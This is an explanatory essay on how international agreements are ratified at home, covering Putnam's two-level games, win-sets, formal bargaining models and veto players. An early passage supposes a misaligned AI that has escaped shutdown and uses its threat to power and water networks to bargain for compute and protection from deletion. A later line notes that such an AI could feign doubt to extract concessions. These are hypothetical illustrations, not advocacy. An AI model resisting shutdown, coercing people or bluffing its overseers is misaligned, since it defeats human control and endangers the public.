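# Domestic ratification of international agreements, and whether humans could ratify a deal with an AI

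## What has to happen at home before an international agreement binds?

An international agreement usually has to be accepted twice, first by the negotiators who settle the text and then by institutions inside each side, which decide whether to accept it and carry it out. The second decision is called domestic ratification. It may require a two-thirds vote of the Senate in the United States, or an act of parliament, a referendum or the consent of a constitutional court in other countries. Lawyers study ratification to establish when a state must carry out an agreement, and political scientists study it to explain why some agreements are accepted at home and others are not.

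A negotiator can promise in good faith and still fail to deliver. In the Kennedy Round, the world trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports by valuing them at the price of competing American goods. Congress would not pass the change. A few years later, Prime Minister Sato of Japan made President Nixon a promise about textiles but could not get it carried out in Tokyo. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) cites both as commitments that failed because the people who made them could not guarantee acceptance at home.

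Officials who tried to bargain with an AI system after partly losing control of it would have the same difficulty. Suppose that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, is running on servers that nobody can quickly shut down, and that it could seriously damage power and water networks. Officials offer it a guaranteed supply of computing power and legal protection against deletion if it leaves the infrastructure intact. But a legislature might have to approve the money, private companies might own the data centres, a court could strike down the protection, and a later government could repeal it. An AI that took this into account would have reason to discount the offer, even if it thought the officials were sincere. If it discounted the offer enough, there would be no deal, even though both sides preferred one to a fight.

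### From negotiation to performance

The legal steps are clearest for treaties. The standard rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states drew up in 1969 and Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980. The convention covers only written agreements between states, so it would not govern a deal with an AI, but it distinguishes stages of making an agreement that people often treat as one.

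The first stage is negotiation. A government gives its representative "full powers", a document authorising them to act for the state, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers don't need one. Any government can stop the process at this stage by walking out. Opponents at home can also stop it without a vote. Putnam gives the example of the arms-for-hostages talks between the United States and Iran in the 1980s. Both governments seem to have wanted the deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

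The next step is signature, which can bind a state at once if the treaty provides for that, but many treaties also require ratification. A state that has signed such a treaty does not yet have to carry it out, but until it makes clear that it will not join, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

The next step is approval at home, which the convention leaves to each country's own law. If all hundred US senators vote, thirty-four can block a treaty. A treaty can also fail without a vote. Jimmy Carter complained in his memoirs, which Putnam quotes, that the Senate never considers many treaties.

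Ratification in the legal sense is a separate step that comes after domestic approval. The state tells the other parties that it accepts the treaty as binding, normally by exchanging formal documents with them or by depositing one with whoever keeps the treaty's records. A favourable vote in a legislature allows this step but does not complete it, so a government that changes its mind, or a new government elected after the vote, can still stop the treaty.

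A treaty may not be in force even after a state has ratified it. It takes effect when the conditions it sets are met or, if it sets none, when every negotiating state has accepted it, so foreign governments and parliaments can delay it. The United Kingdom deposited its ratification of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties on 25 June 1971, but the convention did not enter into force until 27 January 1980 because too few other states had joined.

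The last step is implementation. Once a treaty is in force, a state must perform it in good faith and may not use its own law as an excuse for failing to do so. The convention allows one narrow exception, which applies if the state's consent broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties and the violation would have been obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. But this legal duty does not guarantee the necessary budget or regulations. Legislatures, agencies and courts can all obstruct performance, and so can people who hold no office. If labour unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, the agreement fails at home just as it would if parliament had rejected it.

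### The Bonn summit of 1978

To explain how international bargaining and domestic politics affect each other, Putnam described a national leader negotiating at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the international table, and party leaders, legislators, government departments and interest groups sit at the domestic one. Raising energy prices may be sensible at the first table and ruinous at the second, but the leader can't adopt a different price policy for each.

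His own case was the economic summit that seven governments held in Bonn on 16 and 17 July 1978. Western economies were still struggling after the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies and join the United States as "locomotives" for everyone else. The Germans and the Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt complained that the Americans imported too much oil. Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

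The G7 declaration (1978) set out a package agreed by the leaders. West Germany undertook to "propose to the legislative bodies", by the end of August, extra measures worth up to 1 percent of national product, but did not promise that those bodies would agree. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan said he was determined to reach a growth target about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's result. The United States promised measures to save about 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1985, and said it was determined to raise domestic oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980. The leaders said they would now seek parliamentary and public support for the whole package.

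Fukuda was considering the reaction in Japan while the leaders edited the declaration. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, the French president wanted the text to name Japan's target of 7 percent. Fukuda was willing to let the other leaders quote him as saying 7 percent, but he expected criticism at home if the declaration singled Japan out. He accepted Carter's wording, which gave the target as 1.5 points above the previous year, although journalists could work out nearly the same number from it.

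In Putnam's account, each of the three governments contained a minority that already wanted what the foreign governments were demanding. Officials in Schmidt's own office and in the Economics Ministry had argued privately for more stimulus early in 1978, as had people in the Social Democratic party and the unions. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, and the banks, above all the Bundesbank, opposed them. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, but his closest advisers knew that he favoured the policy and was letting others push him into it. In Tokyo, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency, business groups and some politicians of the ruling party used American pressure as an argument against the Ministry of Finance. One finance official attributed the result to 70 percent foreign pressure and 30 percent internal politics, while a trade official guessed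 half and half. Carter's economic officials wanted a tougher energy policy than his political aides would accept, and American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

Germany and Japan enacted their parts first. More than six months later, in April 1979, Carter acted on oil with a gradual schedule that would bring prices to world levels by October 1981. That was about nine months after the declaration's deadline and well after the 1980 presidential election. He used administrative powers, which let him bypass the opponents in Congress who had blocked decontrol under Nixon and Ford and were still blocking it. Supporters and opponents of decontrol agreed that the Bonn pledge had been central to the argument inside the administration.

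Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary, since the minorities would otherwise have lost, but that it would not have been enough without them. Carter told the press afterwards that each leader had tried not to promise more than he could deliver. The evidence on the oil decision is fairly direct, but Putnam concedes that it is harder to establish the wider counterfactual claim that none of the three would have moved so far or so soon without the summit. Bonn was also unusual. Putnam and the British diplomat Nicholas Bayne called it "a rare and perhaps even unique example" of economic coordination, in a passage quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation*. The case shows that domestic division can help an agreement through, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

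### Level I, Level II and the win-set

Putnam calls the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the separate process inside each side Level II. The chief negotiator, who may be a person or a government, bargains at Level I and must also win acceptance at Level II. Putnam uses "ratification" much more broadly than lawyers do, to mean any Level II decision, formal or informal, that is required to endorse or carry out an agreement. The German legislature's decision on the stimulus was a ratification in this sense, and so was the quarrel among Carter's advisers over oil prices, although the Bonn summit produced no treaty. The process does not have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

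A veto player is a person or body that must consent before the status quo can change. The US Senate is a veto player for treaties, but a single senator is not, because a treaty can pass without his vote. The chief negotiator is usually a veto player too, since he can refuse to conclude a deal that his own side would have accepted.

A side's win-set is the set of all possible Level I agreements that would get the necessary majority at Level II in a simple yes-or-no vote. That vote is always between the agreement and what happens if it fails, not between the agreement and a better one the ratifiers would have liked. Failure often means the status quo, but sometimes it means a situation that is getting worse.

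Putnam shows with a small example how much this matters. Take two possible agreements, A and B, and a simple majority rule:

| Share of ratifiers | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | A | no agreement | B |
| 45% | B | no agreement | A |
| 10% | B | A | no agreement |

B beats A by 55 to 45 in a direct vote. But each also beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so both are in the win-set and the negotiator can get either one ratified. If instead 90 percent have the first row's ranking and 10 percent have the last row's, A passes unanimously and B gets 10 percent, so only A is in the win-set. The more united side can therefore ratify fewer agreements, which is the arithmetic behind the Bonn story.

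A deal can succeed only if it lies in both sides' win-sets. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons. In Putnam's reading, the two win-sets did not overlap. Larger win-sets make an overlap more likely, though a small one may help a negotiator get better terms.

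The yes-or-no rule exists because both sides must accept the same text. Suppose two governments agree to keep 100 missiles each, but one legislature approves the treaty on condition that its own side may keep 120. The other side agreed to equal limits and may well refuse the change. An amendment at home therefore counts as a rejection until the other side accepts it, which means sending the text back to the negotiators and perhaps through the other legislature again.

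Ratifying bodies sometimes attach reservations, conditions or interpretations on which their consent depends, and Putnam admits that this practice is somewhat at odds with his rule. The convention in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office print departs further from the rule for treaties with many parties. It lets a state exclude or modify the effect of a provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the change is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Another state that raises no objection for twelve months is normally treated as having accepted the change. But if a treaty has few parties and each consented only on the condition that the whole treaty applies to all of them, every party must accept the reservation, so Putnam's rule holds in full.

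### Cheating and failing to deliver

Voluntary defection means choosing to break a promise because breaking it is advantageous. Involuntary defection means failing to keep a promise because ratification failed at home. The American Selling Price case was an involuntary defection, because the negotiators had made a deal but Congress did not pass the law it required.

The Bonn deal gave Carter an excellent opportunity to renege voluntarily. Its commitments were not sequenced to protect one party if another reneged, and by early 1979 Germany and Japan had irrevocably done their share. A president who cared only about immediate advantage would have kept the benefits and done nothing about oil prices. Yet Putnam reports that virtually nobody in the administration, on either side of the oil debate, treated the pledge as irrelevant. During the negotiations, the other governments had worried about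 whether Carter was able to deliver, and the Americans worked hard to persuade them that he could deliver all he was offering.

The two risks call for different safeguards. A leader who is tempted to cheat may refrain if he expects to deal with the same partners again, but that expectation does little when a leader wants to carry out the agreement and loses the vote. His partners then need either good information about his legislature or a way to delay carrying out their own side until it has acted. Putnam points out that negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never submit a deal that was going to fail, so involuntary defection happens only when someone has misjudged. Good information is scarce, however. At Bonn the negotiators were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals, and most American officials did not see what Schmidt was doing at home.

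An outsider may also be unable to tell which kind of defection has occurred, because a leader who regrets a bargain can let it fail in parliament and then blame parliament. Fear that ratification will fail can also prevent an agreement from being reached. In 1985–87, German officials held back from economic coordination because they doubted that the Reagan administration could get a deficit cut approved at home, whatever the president intended.

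Some promises fail in neither way. According to a State Department record on the follow-up to the 1977 summit, Germany missed its growth target because of forecasting errors, and structural problems in the Japanese economy kept Japan's trade surplus from shrinking. No ratifier had refused either commitment, and both governments said that their summit commitments had influenced the expansionary decisions they took that September.

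Under the Vienna Convention, a state's liability depends on timing and hardly at all on motive. A state commits no breach if it signs a treaty that requires ratification and its legislature then rejects it, but once the treaty is in force, the state is in breach if the legislature refuses the necessary money, even if the president lobbied hard for it.

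## Does a domestic veto help or hurt the negotiator?

A legislature's power to reject an agreement is a risk for the negotiator, but it can also help in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously threaten its chances in the Senate. Putnam cites both warnings as examples of a common tactic. The Americans could refuse a demand by saying that the Senate would never approve it, without having to call the demand unreasonable.

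The economist Thomas Schelling had described the tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage that Putnam quotes, he traced a negotiator's power to "a manifest inability to make concessions and meet demands". If the law limits what a government may accept, and the other side can see the limit, the government can hold its position without seeming merely stubborn. Political scientists now use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that a negotiator who needs ratification at home gets better terms abroad. Schelling also warned that a government can commit itself to terms the other side is unable to meet, and the talks then end in stalemate or breakdown.

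### A legislature of one hundred

Suppose two countries are dividing an annual catch of 100 units from a shared fishery. The home country has 100 legislators, numbered from 1 to 100. Legislator i accepts any deal that gives the home country at least 20 + 0.4i units, so the minimum rises from 20.4 for legislator 1 to 60 for legislator 100.

To win a simple majority, the negotiator must satisfy legislator 51, who wants 40.4. A two-thirds rule requires the vote of legislator 67, who wants 46.8.

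| | Simple majority (51 votes) | Two-thirds (67 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest share that would pass | 40.4 | 46.8 |
| Possible deals if the other side concedes up to 50 | 40.4 to 50 | 46.8 to 50 |
| Possible deals if it concedes only up to 45 | 40.4 to 45 | none |
| Smallest share if every threshold falls by 10 | 30.4 | 36.8 |

If the other side can go to 50, the two-thirds rule removes the deals that are worst for the home country. Negotiators who split the range of possible deals evenly would settle on 48.4 under that rule, rather than 45.2 under a simple majority. If the other side can go only to 45, the simple majority still allows a deal and the two-thirds rule prevents one. Unanimity would require 60, which is more than the other side can accept in either case. Putnam illustrates the same danger with a country that gains from raising its required majority, then demands unanimity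 and suddenly finds the talks deadlocked.

Whether a government should want the stricter rule depends on how sure it is of the other side's limit. Suppose that limit is either 50 or 45, the negotiators settle at the midpoint of the available range, and the home government values no agreement the same as a share of 30. If the limit is 50, the government gets 48.4 under the two-thirds rule and 45.2 under a simple majority, so the stricter rule gains it 3.2 points. If the limit is 45, the two-thirds rule prevents an agreement, and the government gets the equivalent of 30 instead of 42.7, a loss of 12.7 points. The stricter rule therefore gives a better average only if the chance that the limit is 50 is above about 80 percent.

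Suppose the fishery will collapse unless the two countries agree, so every legislator becomes willing to accept 10 points less. A deal is now possible under both rules, even if the other side will concede at most 45 points. But the home negotiator loses leverage. If the other side will concede up to 50, splitting the range under the two-thirds rule now gives the home side 43.4 points instead of 48.4.

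Putnam argues that the less people at home lose without an agreement, the smaller the win-set. He expects families with two wage earners to be readier to strike than families with one. He also expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most citizens lose little when talks fail, to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains when they do.

### Hawks and doves, or different interests

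All the legislators in the fishery example want a larger share for their country. They disagree only about how much to demand, since demanding more risks getting nothing. Putnam calls such disputes homogeneous, and his examples include the Panama Canal and the American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic arms. A president is unlikely to face complaints at home that a treaty cuts the opponent's weapons too deeply. The more concessions he wins, the better his odds of ratification, and domestic hawks give him a credible reason to ask for more.

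This kind of division doesn't make a deal easier. If all 100 legislators had the average threshold of 40.2, the two-thirds rule would require no more than a simple majority does. The rule raises the required threshold to 46.8 only because some legislators are much more hawkish than others.

When people at home want different things, division can instead widen the win-set, as in Putnam's example of groups of 45, 45 and 10 percent, where either of two rival texts could pass. Economic stimulus divides people this way, because bankers may think a programme goes too far while unions think it doesn't go far enough. A negotiator can't win such people over simply by getting "more", but he may find silent allies on the other side. Putnam suggests that Italian bankers, for instance, might welcome foreign demands for a tighter Italian monetary policy.

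But the wider win-set also hurts the home negotiator's bargaining position. If both texts can pass at home, the foreign negotiator can insist on the one he prefers, and the home negotiator can't honestly reply that his legislature would reject it. Division over different interests therefore makes agreement more likely but weakens the excuse on which the Schelling conjecture relies.

Governments can also lose the advantage by fixing their position too early. Putnam points out that binding instructions may exclude a text that both countries would have ratified. When the United States prepared for the Law of the Sea negotiations, the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each department sets the national position on its own issue, the combined package will almost certainly be unacceptable to other countries.

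### A constraint has to change the bargain

Win-sets determine which deals could pass, but not which of them the negotiators will choose. Predicting that requires a theory of bargaining. One common choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. In the fishery example, if the home negotiator values no agreement at 30 and the other side will concede at most 50, a home share of s gives a product of (s − 30)(50 − s), which is greatest when s is 40.

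A legislature that would accept 35 then changes nothing, because the negotiators would have given the home country 40 anyway. One that needs 40.4 changes the result slightly, and one that needs 46.8 changes it a lot. If the legislature insists on 52, there is no agreement.

In *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, Milner and Rosendorff (1997) found a similar pattern in a model of an executive who negotiates a trade agreement that a legislature must approve. When no election falls between the negotiation and the legislature's vote, the executive can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. Greater division between the executive and the legislature also makes the agreement more protectionist.

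The size of the advantage depends on the bargaining theory. Milner and Rosendorff used the Nash solution. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that we should expect negotiators to compromise in ways that Milner and Rosendorff's version of it does not allow. In the fishery example, moving from a simple majority to two-thirds is worth 6.4 points to the home country under the Nash solution, but only half as much if the negotiators split the range of deals that could pass.

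A small win-set may also exclude deals that the negotiator wanted. For example, a president who favours free trade may have to give up a market-opening agreement. Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that almost any result is possible if a ratifier's only role is to limit which deals can pass. The ratifier can help or harm either negotiator, or both, and may help a weak bargainer while hurting a strong one.

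Many early models also constrained only one side. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) gave both negotiators a ratifier. When everyone knows the constraints, a negotiator with a high constraint facing one with a low or medium constraint gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other negotiator gets a worse one. So the advantage comes from being more constrained than the other side. In the fishery example, if the foreign legislature will go no higher than 48, the two-thirds rule leaves only the range from 46.8 to 48. If its limit is 46, no deal is possible.

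### Better terms for whom?

A domestic veto can get a country a better deal but leave its leader worse off. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, compared leaders who answer to different voters. A nationally elected president benefits from a ratification constraint because he values gains anywhere in the country. But a leader can lose from the constraint if the ratifying legislators represent different voters. Tarar's example is a coalition or minority government made up of parties with opposing constituencies.

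Suppose a prime minister who needs no one's approval could win 40 points for the country and direct all of them to his own party's voters. His coalition partners then get a veto and demand 15 points for their own voters. The foreign government, worried about rejection, raises its offer to 48. The country gains 8 points, but the prime minister's voters get 33 instead of 40.

Humphreys traces this result to Tarar's assumption that legislators receive a payoff of their own if they refuse to ratify. Without that payoff, the constraint on the prime minister disappears, however many legislators there are and however cleverly they behave. The warning to coalition leaders therefore applies where the ratifiers lose little by rejecting a deal. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi model two countries negotiating a treaty that creates winners and losers inside each. They study how the bargaining rules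 within a country affect its power abroad and the inequality among its people.

Leaders also care about staying in office, and foreign governments sometimes make concessions to keep them there. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a city that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed, the weak Italian government said that it could lose the election if it got nothing. According to Putnam, the British negotiator Geoffrey Harrison recalled that the Italians used this argument two or three times and that it "almost always took a trick". Harrison was negotiating with the Italians, so his account is more persuasive than their own would be. Torrijos had a similar advantage in 1977, when the Americans calculated that delay endangered his position and that a Panama without him would probably be impossible to deal with.

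Elections are less helpful to the negotiator in later models. In one by Hayes and Smith (1997), which Humphreys describes, no one ratifies the deal, but voters can replace the negotiator with someone who may change it. A leader can then warn foreigners that bad terms will bring a more hawkish successor to power. But the same strong rival can unseat the leader even when the threat wins no concession. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) includes a model in which voters choose candidates based on what they expect them to do next. Hawkish leaders' bargaining advantage can then lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries and, in extreme cases, to accept worse terms than a dove would.

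### Bluffing about the legislature

Real negotiators know their own legislature imperfectly and the foreign one even less. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied international crises, found that governments only occasionally tried to assess each other's internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried (quoted in Putnam).

This ignorance tempts negotiators to bluff. A negotiator who convinces the other side that his legislature wants 46.8, when it would accept 40.4, may gain the difference. His claim is plausible because he presumably knows his own politics best. But every negotiator has the same incentive. Harrison called complaints about domestic limits "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation", so the other side learns very little from the complaint alone.

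Stronger evidence of domestic constraints has greater drawbacks. A union leader can hold a strike vote, and a government can publicly denounce unfair foreign trade practices. Putnam warns that such campaigns may permanently harden opinion, so that the eventual compromise fails at home. But preparing the public for a compromise makes the negotiator look less tough abroad. A negotiator can also submit a trial agreement and let the legislature reject it, which proves that the constraint is real but takes time.

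The other side can respond to doubtful ratification by asking for more. Imagine a government that must spend 6 points of political effort on an agreement whether or not its partner ratifies, and that will receive a benefit of 10 if the partner does. If ratification is 90 percent likely, the government expects a net gain of 3. At 50 percent it expects to lose 1, so it will refuse unless the partner raises the benefit to at least 12. To restore the original expected gain, the partner would have to offer 18. Putnam adds that a government may pretend to doubt that its partner will ratify to get a larger benefit, and an AI bargaining with human officials could do the same.

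A negotiator therefore has to persuade the other side both that he cannot concede more and that he is certain to deliver what he has offered, though these claims are in tension. Putnam says he should try to make his win-set look "kinky", meaning that the chance of ratification jumps sharply at some point as the terms improve. Ordinarily, when nobody knows the exact thresholds, the chance rises gradually. In the fishery example, the home negotiator would want the other side to believe that a share of 45 is almost sure to pass and that 44 is almost sure to fail.

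Carter did something close to this in 1978. Before the Bonn summit he sent Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to see Chancellor Schmidt, and he later discussed his political difficulties with Schmidt at length. Schmidt came to accept that Carter could not lift controls on oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. A negotiator can also pick a conspicuous point, such as an even split, because "half" is easier to defend at home than 48 percent. These tactics suit negotiations over how to divide something. When the two sides are looking for an unusual package that would benefit both, they need fairly accurate information about what each legislature wants, and bluffing makes that information harder to get.

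*When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) adds uncertainty to a formal version of Putnam's theory. In the model, negotiators divide a benefit cooperatively, and the ratifier, who can set a minimum acceptable share, votes yes or no. When the uncertainty is only between the countries, a domestic constraint may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but it does not endanger ratification. Ratification can fail when the negotiator is unsure about his own legislature. This fits Putnam's point that involuntary defection requires a misjudgement.

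Iida found that the constraint may still raise the negotiator's expected payoff in that case. In the fishery example, suppose a deal at 48.4 has a 90 percent chance of passing and failure is again worth 30. The expected payoff is about 46.6, which is better than a guaranteed 45.2.

In other models, a domestic veto can help the negotiator less or even hurt. When Milner and Rosendorff added an election, which left the executive unsure what the legislature would want, greater division at home raised the probability that ratification would fail and reduced the executive's influence over the foreign country. Tarar found that incomplete information can reverse the Schelling conjecture, although it does not always remove the advantage of a high constraint. In one equilibrium, delay leaves both sides worse off than if neither had faced a constraint. A common explanation for delay in bargaining is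 that a constrained negotiator has to refuse offers for a while to show that the constraint is real, because a bluffer would lose too much by doing the same.

### Ratifiers who hold out for more

So far every legislator has accepted any deal better than no agreement. A more calculating legislator might reject a tolerable deal in the hope of a better one. In the simple-majority case, suppose the negotiator brings home 45.2 when everyone knows the other side could have gone to 50. Sixty-three legislators prefer this deal to no agreement. If thirteen of them vote no to force another round, only fifty votes remain, and the deal fails by one vote. Putnam suggests in a footnote that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have reasoned this way about the Versailles Treaty in 1919.

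Humphreys built a model around this behaviour. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and an accepted offer goes to a ratifier. If the ratifier approves, the deal takes effect and bargaining ends. If not, the status quo lasts for another round and the other negotiator makes the next offer. Everyone prefers any deal to permanent failure and would rather have a given deal now than later.

Under Putnam's definition, all possible deals are then in the ratifier's win-set, so the need for approval should not affect the terms. In Humphreys's model, the need for approval can affect the terms greatly, because the ratifier compares the present offer with the one it expects next. The veto has no effect if the next offer isn't worth waiting for.

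His divide-the-dollar example shows how patience increases bargaining power. Suppose both negotiators value a dollar next round at 80 cents today. Without a ratifier, the first negotiator must offer the second about 44 cents when it is his turn to propose. Now give the second side a ratifier who receives a small fixed fraction of that side's share and values next round's dollar at 90 cents. The first negotiator is then in effect bargaining with the ratifier, so he must offer a share x that is at least 0.9 times what the second side could get by waiting. By waiting, the second side could keep everything except the least the first negotiator would accept, which is 0.8 times the 1 − x that he expects to keep in the round after. So x = 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − x)), which gives about 64 cents. Even if the ratifier takes 5 percent of that, the second negotiator receives 61 cents instead of 44.

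The advantage disappears if the ratifier is no more patient than the negotiator it constrains. It also disappears if the negotiators keep the whole dollar, since a ratifier that gets nothing from either offer has no reason to wait for the second.

Humphreys also gives a case in which the ratifier hurts both negotiators. They bargain over two issues and are so impatient that each would accept the other's ideal package rather than wait. A very patient ratifier wants movement on both issues. When the second negotiator makes the offer, she has to concede something to win the ratifier's approval, and she loses least by conceding on the issue she cares about less. The first negotiator cares intensely about that issue and wants the opposite. His payoff falls from 9 to 8.3 and hers from 10 to 9.7. Humphreys regards this as an extreme case, because it requires great impatience and little room to trade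 one negotiator's gains against the other's.

When a deal covers two issues, it also matters which one the ratifier and the negotiator disagree on. In his calculations, the negotiator gains from a ratifier who is more extreme than the negotiator on the issue that divides the two countries. The negotiator does worse if the disagreement is on an issue where the two countries' negotiators already agree, because the other side can then satisfy the ratifier on that issue and give the negotiator nothing he wants. This qualifies the Bonn story, since domestic disagreement over a second issue may let the foreign side win approval while conceding little.

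Jongryn Mo's 1994 model, which Humphreys re-examined, already allowed for ratifiers who think ahead. Mo's domestic players can reject a proposed division in the hope of making a later proposal themselves. A demanding player at home can then help the negotiator, because the foreign side expects to gain less from delay. But if that player holds a veto, his growing demands can also hurt the negotiator. When Humphreys set the ratifiers' chance of becoming proposers to zero, both effects disappeared. The leverage in Mo's model came from the possibility that domestic rivals would take over the negotiations, and the right to vote on the result had no effect by itself.

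Iida returned to the subject in 1996 with a model of many ratifiers, each of whom requires a minimum share for the country. According to Humphreys, these voters are mostly sincere, and the only example of strategic voting has one voter and one round. Even so, Iida found that the chance to renegotiate, or a poll taken before the talks, can encourage constituents to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint on the negotiator. If a government polls its legislators to learn the minimum share they would accept, they may therefore overstate it.

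In Humphreys's model, everyone knows what the others want and how patient they are, so the first offer is always acceptable and ratification never fails. Actual legislators have to guess at both. The thirteen in the fishery example are right to vote no if the other side will come back with 48, but if it walks away instead, they lose a deal they preferred to nothing.

### When the conjecture holds

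The models reach different results partly because they make different assumptions about what follows a rejection. Humphreys finds that the conjecture holds very widely, but in his model a no vote only delays a deal by one round, and nobody misjudges anyone else. A legislature that can easily send its negotiators back is close to this case. When a rejection would end the talks for good, Humphreys's mechanism no longer works, and the question is again whether the legislature prefers the deal to no agreement.

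Evidence from actual negotiations is suggestive at best. An article that Meunier co-wrote on trade talks between the European Union and the United States attributes the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators. But successful negotiations show only the benefit of a strict ratification rule, which is better terms. The harm appears in talks that collapse or never begin, which are much harder to count. The American warnings to Panama also do not establish how much more the United States would have conceded if it had needed only fifty-one senators.

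On balance, a ratification requirement is most likely to help a negotiator whose legislature wants more of what he wants. It becomes a liability if the legislature asks for more than the other side can give, or if foreigners can't tell a real constraint from a pretended one. It can also hurt a leader whose own voters bear the burden of the concessions that win over the ratifiers. Putnam judges that the separation of powers in the United States strengthens American negotiators at the table, but also raises the risk of involuntary defection and makes other governments warier of dealing with them.

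## Who can block an agreement, and do more blockers mean more failures?

In the fishery case, one legislature decided, and its decision depended on a single member's threshold. Many agreements need approval from several bodies that answer to different people. A president may need the consent of two chambers, and a prime minister may need the support of three coalition partners.

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) compared political systems by their veto players, the actors whose consent leaders need. These can be institutional, such as a president or a legislative chamber, or partisan, meaning the parties a government depends on. A single-party government on the British model has one veto player, while coalition, presidential and federal systems have several. The labels "presidential" and "parliamentary" can hide how many a system has.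 In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis compares the United States, a presidential system with two chambers and two weak parties, with Denmark, a parliamentary system with one chamber and many strong parties. By his measure the two may be quite similar, because both have several veto players who want different things.

Tsebelis counts two chambers as one veto player if the same disciplined party controls both, because the second chamber then rarely blocks what the first has passed.

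### Why an extra veto may change nothing

Tsebelis argues that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their preferences lie further apart, and when each is more internally united. The number matters mostly because additional players can widen the distance between preferences. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) applies this argument to trade talks. In its model, two executives settle on a tariff by Nash bargaining, and each domestic veto player can only accept the result or keep the existing tariff. Everyone prefers a tariff closer to their own ideal.

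Suppose the foreign executive wants a tariff of 10 percent and the home president wants 30. The table adds domestic veto players one at a time and shows the tariff the executives would agree on.

| Who must agree | Existing tariff 60 | Existing tariff 55 | Existing tariff 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two executives | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Also a legislature that wants 50 | 40 | 45 | no deal |
| Also a coalition party that wants 40 | 40 | 45 | no deal |
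| Also an upper house that wants 58 | 56 | no deal | no deal |

If the legislature's ideal tariff is 50 and the existing tariff is 60, it will accept anything down to 40, which is equally far from its ideal. The executives would prefer 30 but settle for 40. If the existing tariff is 40, the legislature already thinks it too low and rejects any cut, although both executives want one.

The coalition party changes none of the figures. It wants 40, so when the existing tariff is 60 it would accept any tariff from 20 to 60, which includes every deal the legislature would accept. For the same reason, a hundred newcomers with ideal tariffs between 10 and 50 could join without making agreement harder. The upper house does make it harder, because it wants a higher tariff than anyone else.

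If the home president is the most protectionist player on her own side, the legislature has no influence in the model, because she would already refuse any cut in trade barriers that it would refuse.

Real agreements cover several issues, and a newcomer who is moderate on each may still want an unusual combination. A party with moderate views on both tariffs and labour standards might insist on a trade-off between them that nobody else accepts. Tsebelis's result extends to several issues only if the newcomer's preferred package lies between the packages the others want.

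His point about internal unity matches Putnam's argument that a chamber divided over several issues offers more ways to assemble a majority. That argument applies to bodies that decide by simple majority, but a two-thirds rule can reverse it, as in the fishery case.

### How different countries ratify

The United States has three main routes to an international agreement, each with different veto players. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present. A congressional-executive agreement needs an ordinary law, passed by majorities in both houses, either before or after the negotiation. A sole executive agreement relies on the president's existing constitutional powers and needs no vote, though the president may still need Congress to fund what he promised.

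Only about 6 percent of the international agreements the United States made between 1946 and 1972 were treaties. Nearly nine in ten rested at least partly on a statute, and about 6 percent rested only on the president's own authority. Most of the agreements based on statute were routine, so these shares don't show which route presidents choose for the most controversial matters.

The difference in voting rules can decide whether a major agreement passes. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a law but five votes short of what a treaty would have needed. However, the congressional route adds the House of Representatives as a veto player. Trade agreements often use fast track, which prevents Congress from amending the text, but Mansfield and colleagues point out that a majority in each house must still approve the agreement.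 The George W. Bush administration signed trade agreements with Panama, Colombia and South Korea that then waited in Congress for years.

In a parliamentary system, the government normally controls the majority that would have to reject its treaty. British law especially favours the executive. Since 2010 the government has had to lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and it can ratify if neither house objects. The House of Commons can keep delaying ratification by voting against it, but a disciplined majority has little reason to do so.

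Party discipline can fail. In January 2019 the Commons rejected Prime Minister Theresa May's agreement on leaving the European Union by 432 votes to 202, in a vote that a special law required. May led a minority government, and 118 members of her own party voted against the agreement. The Commons rejected it twice more by the end of March. The British government usually counts as one veto player, but it had split into factions, and May needed votes from several of them.

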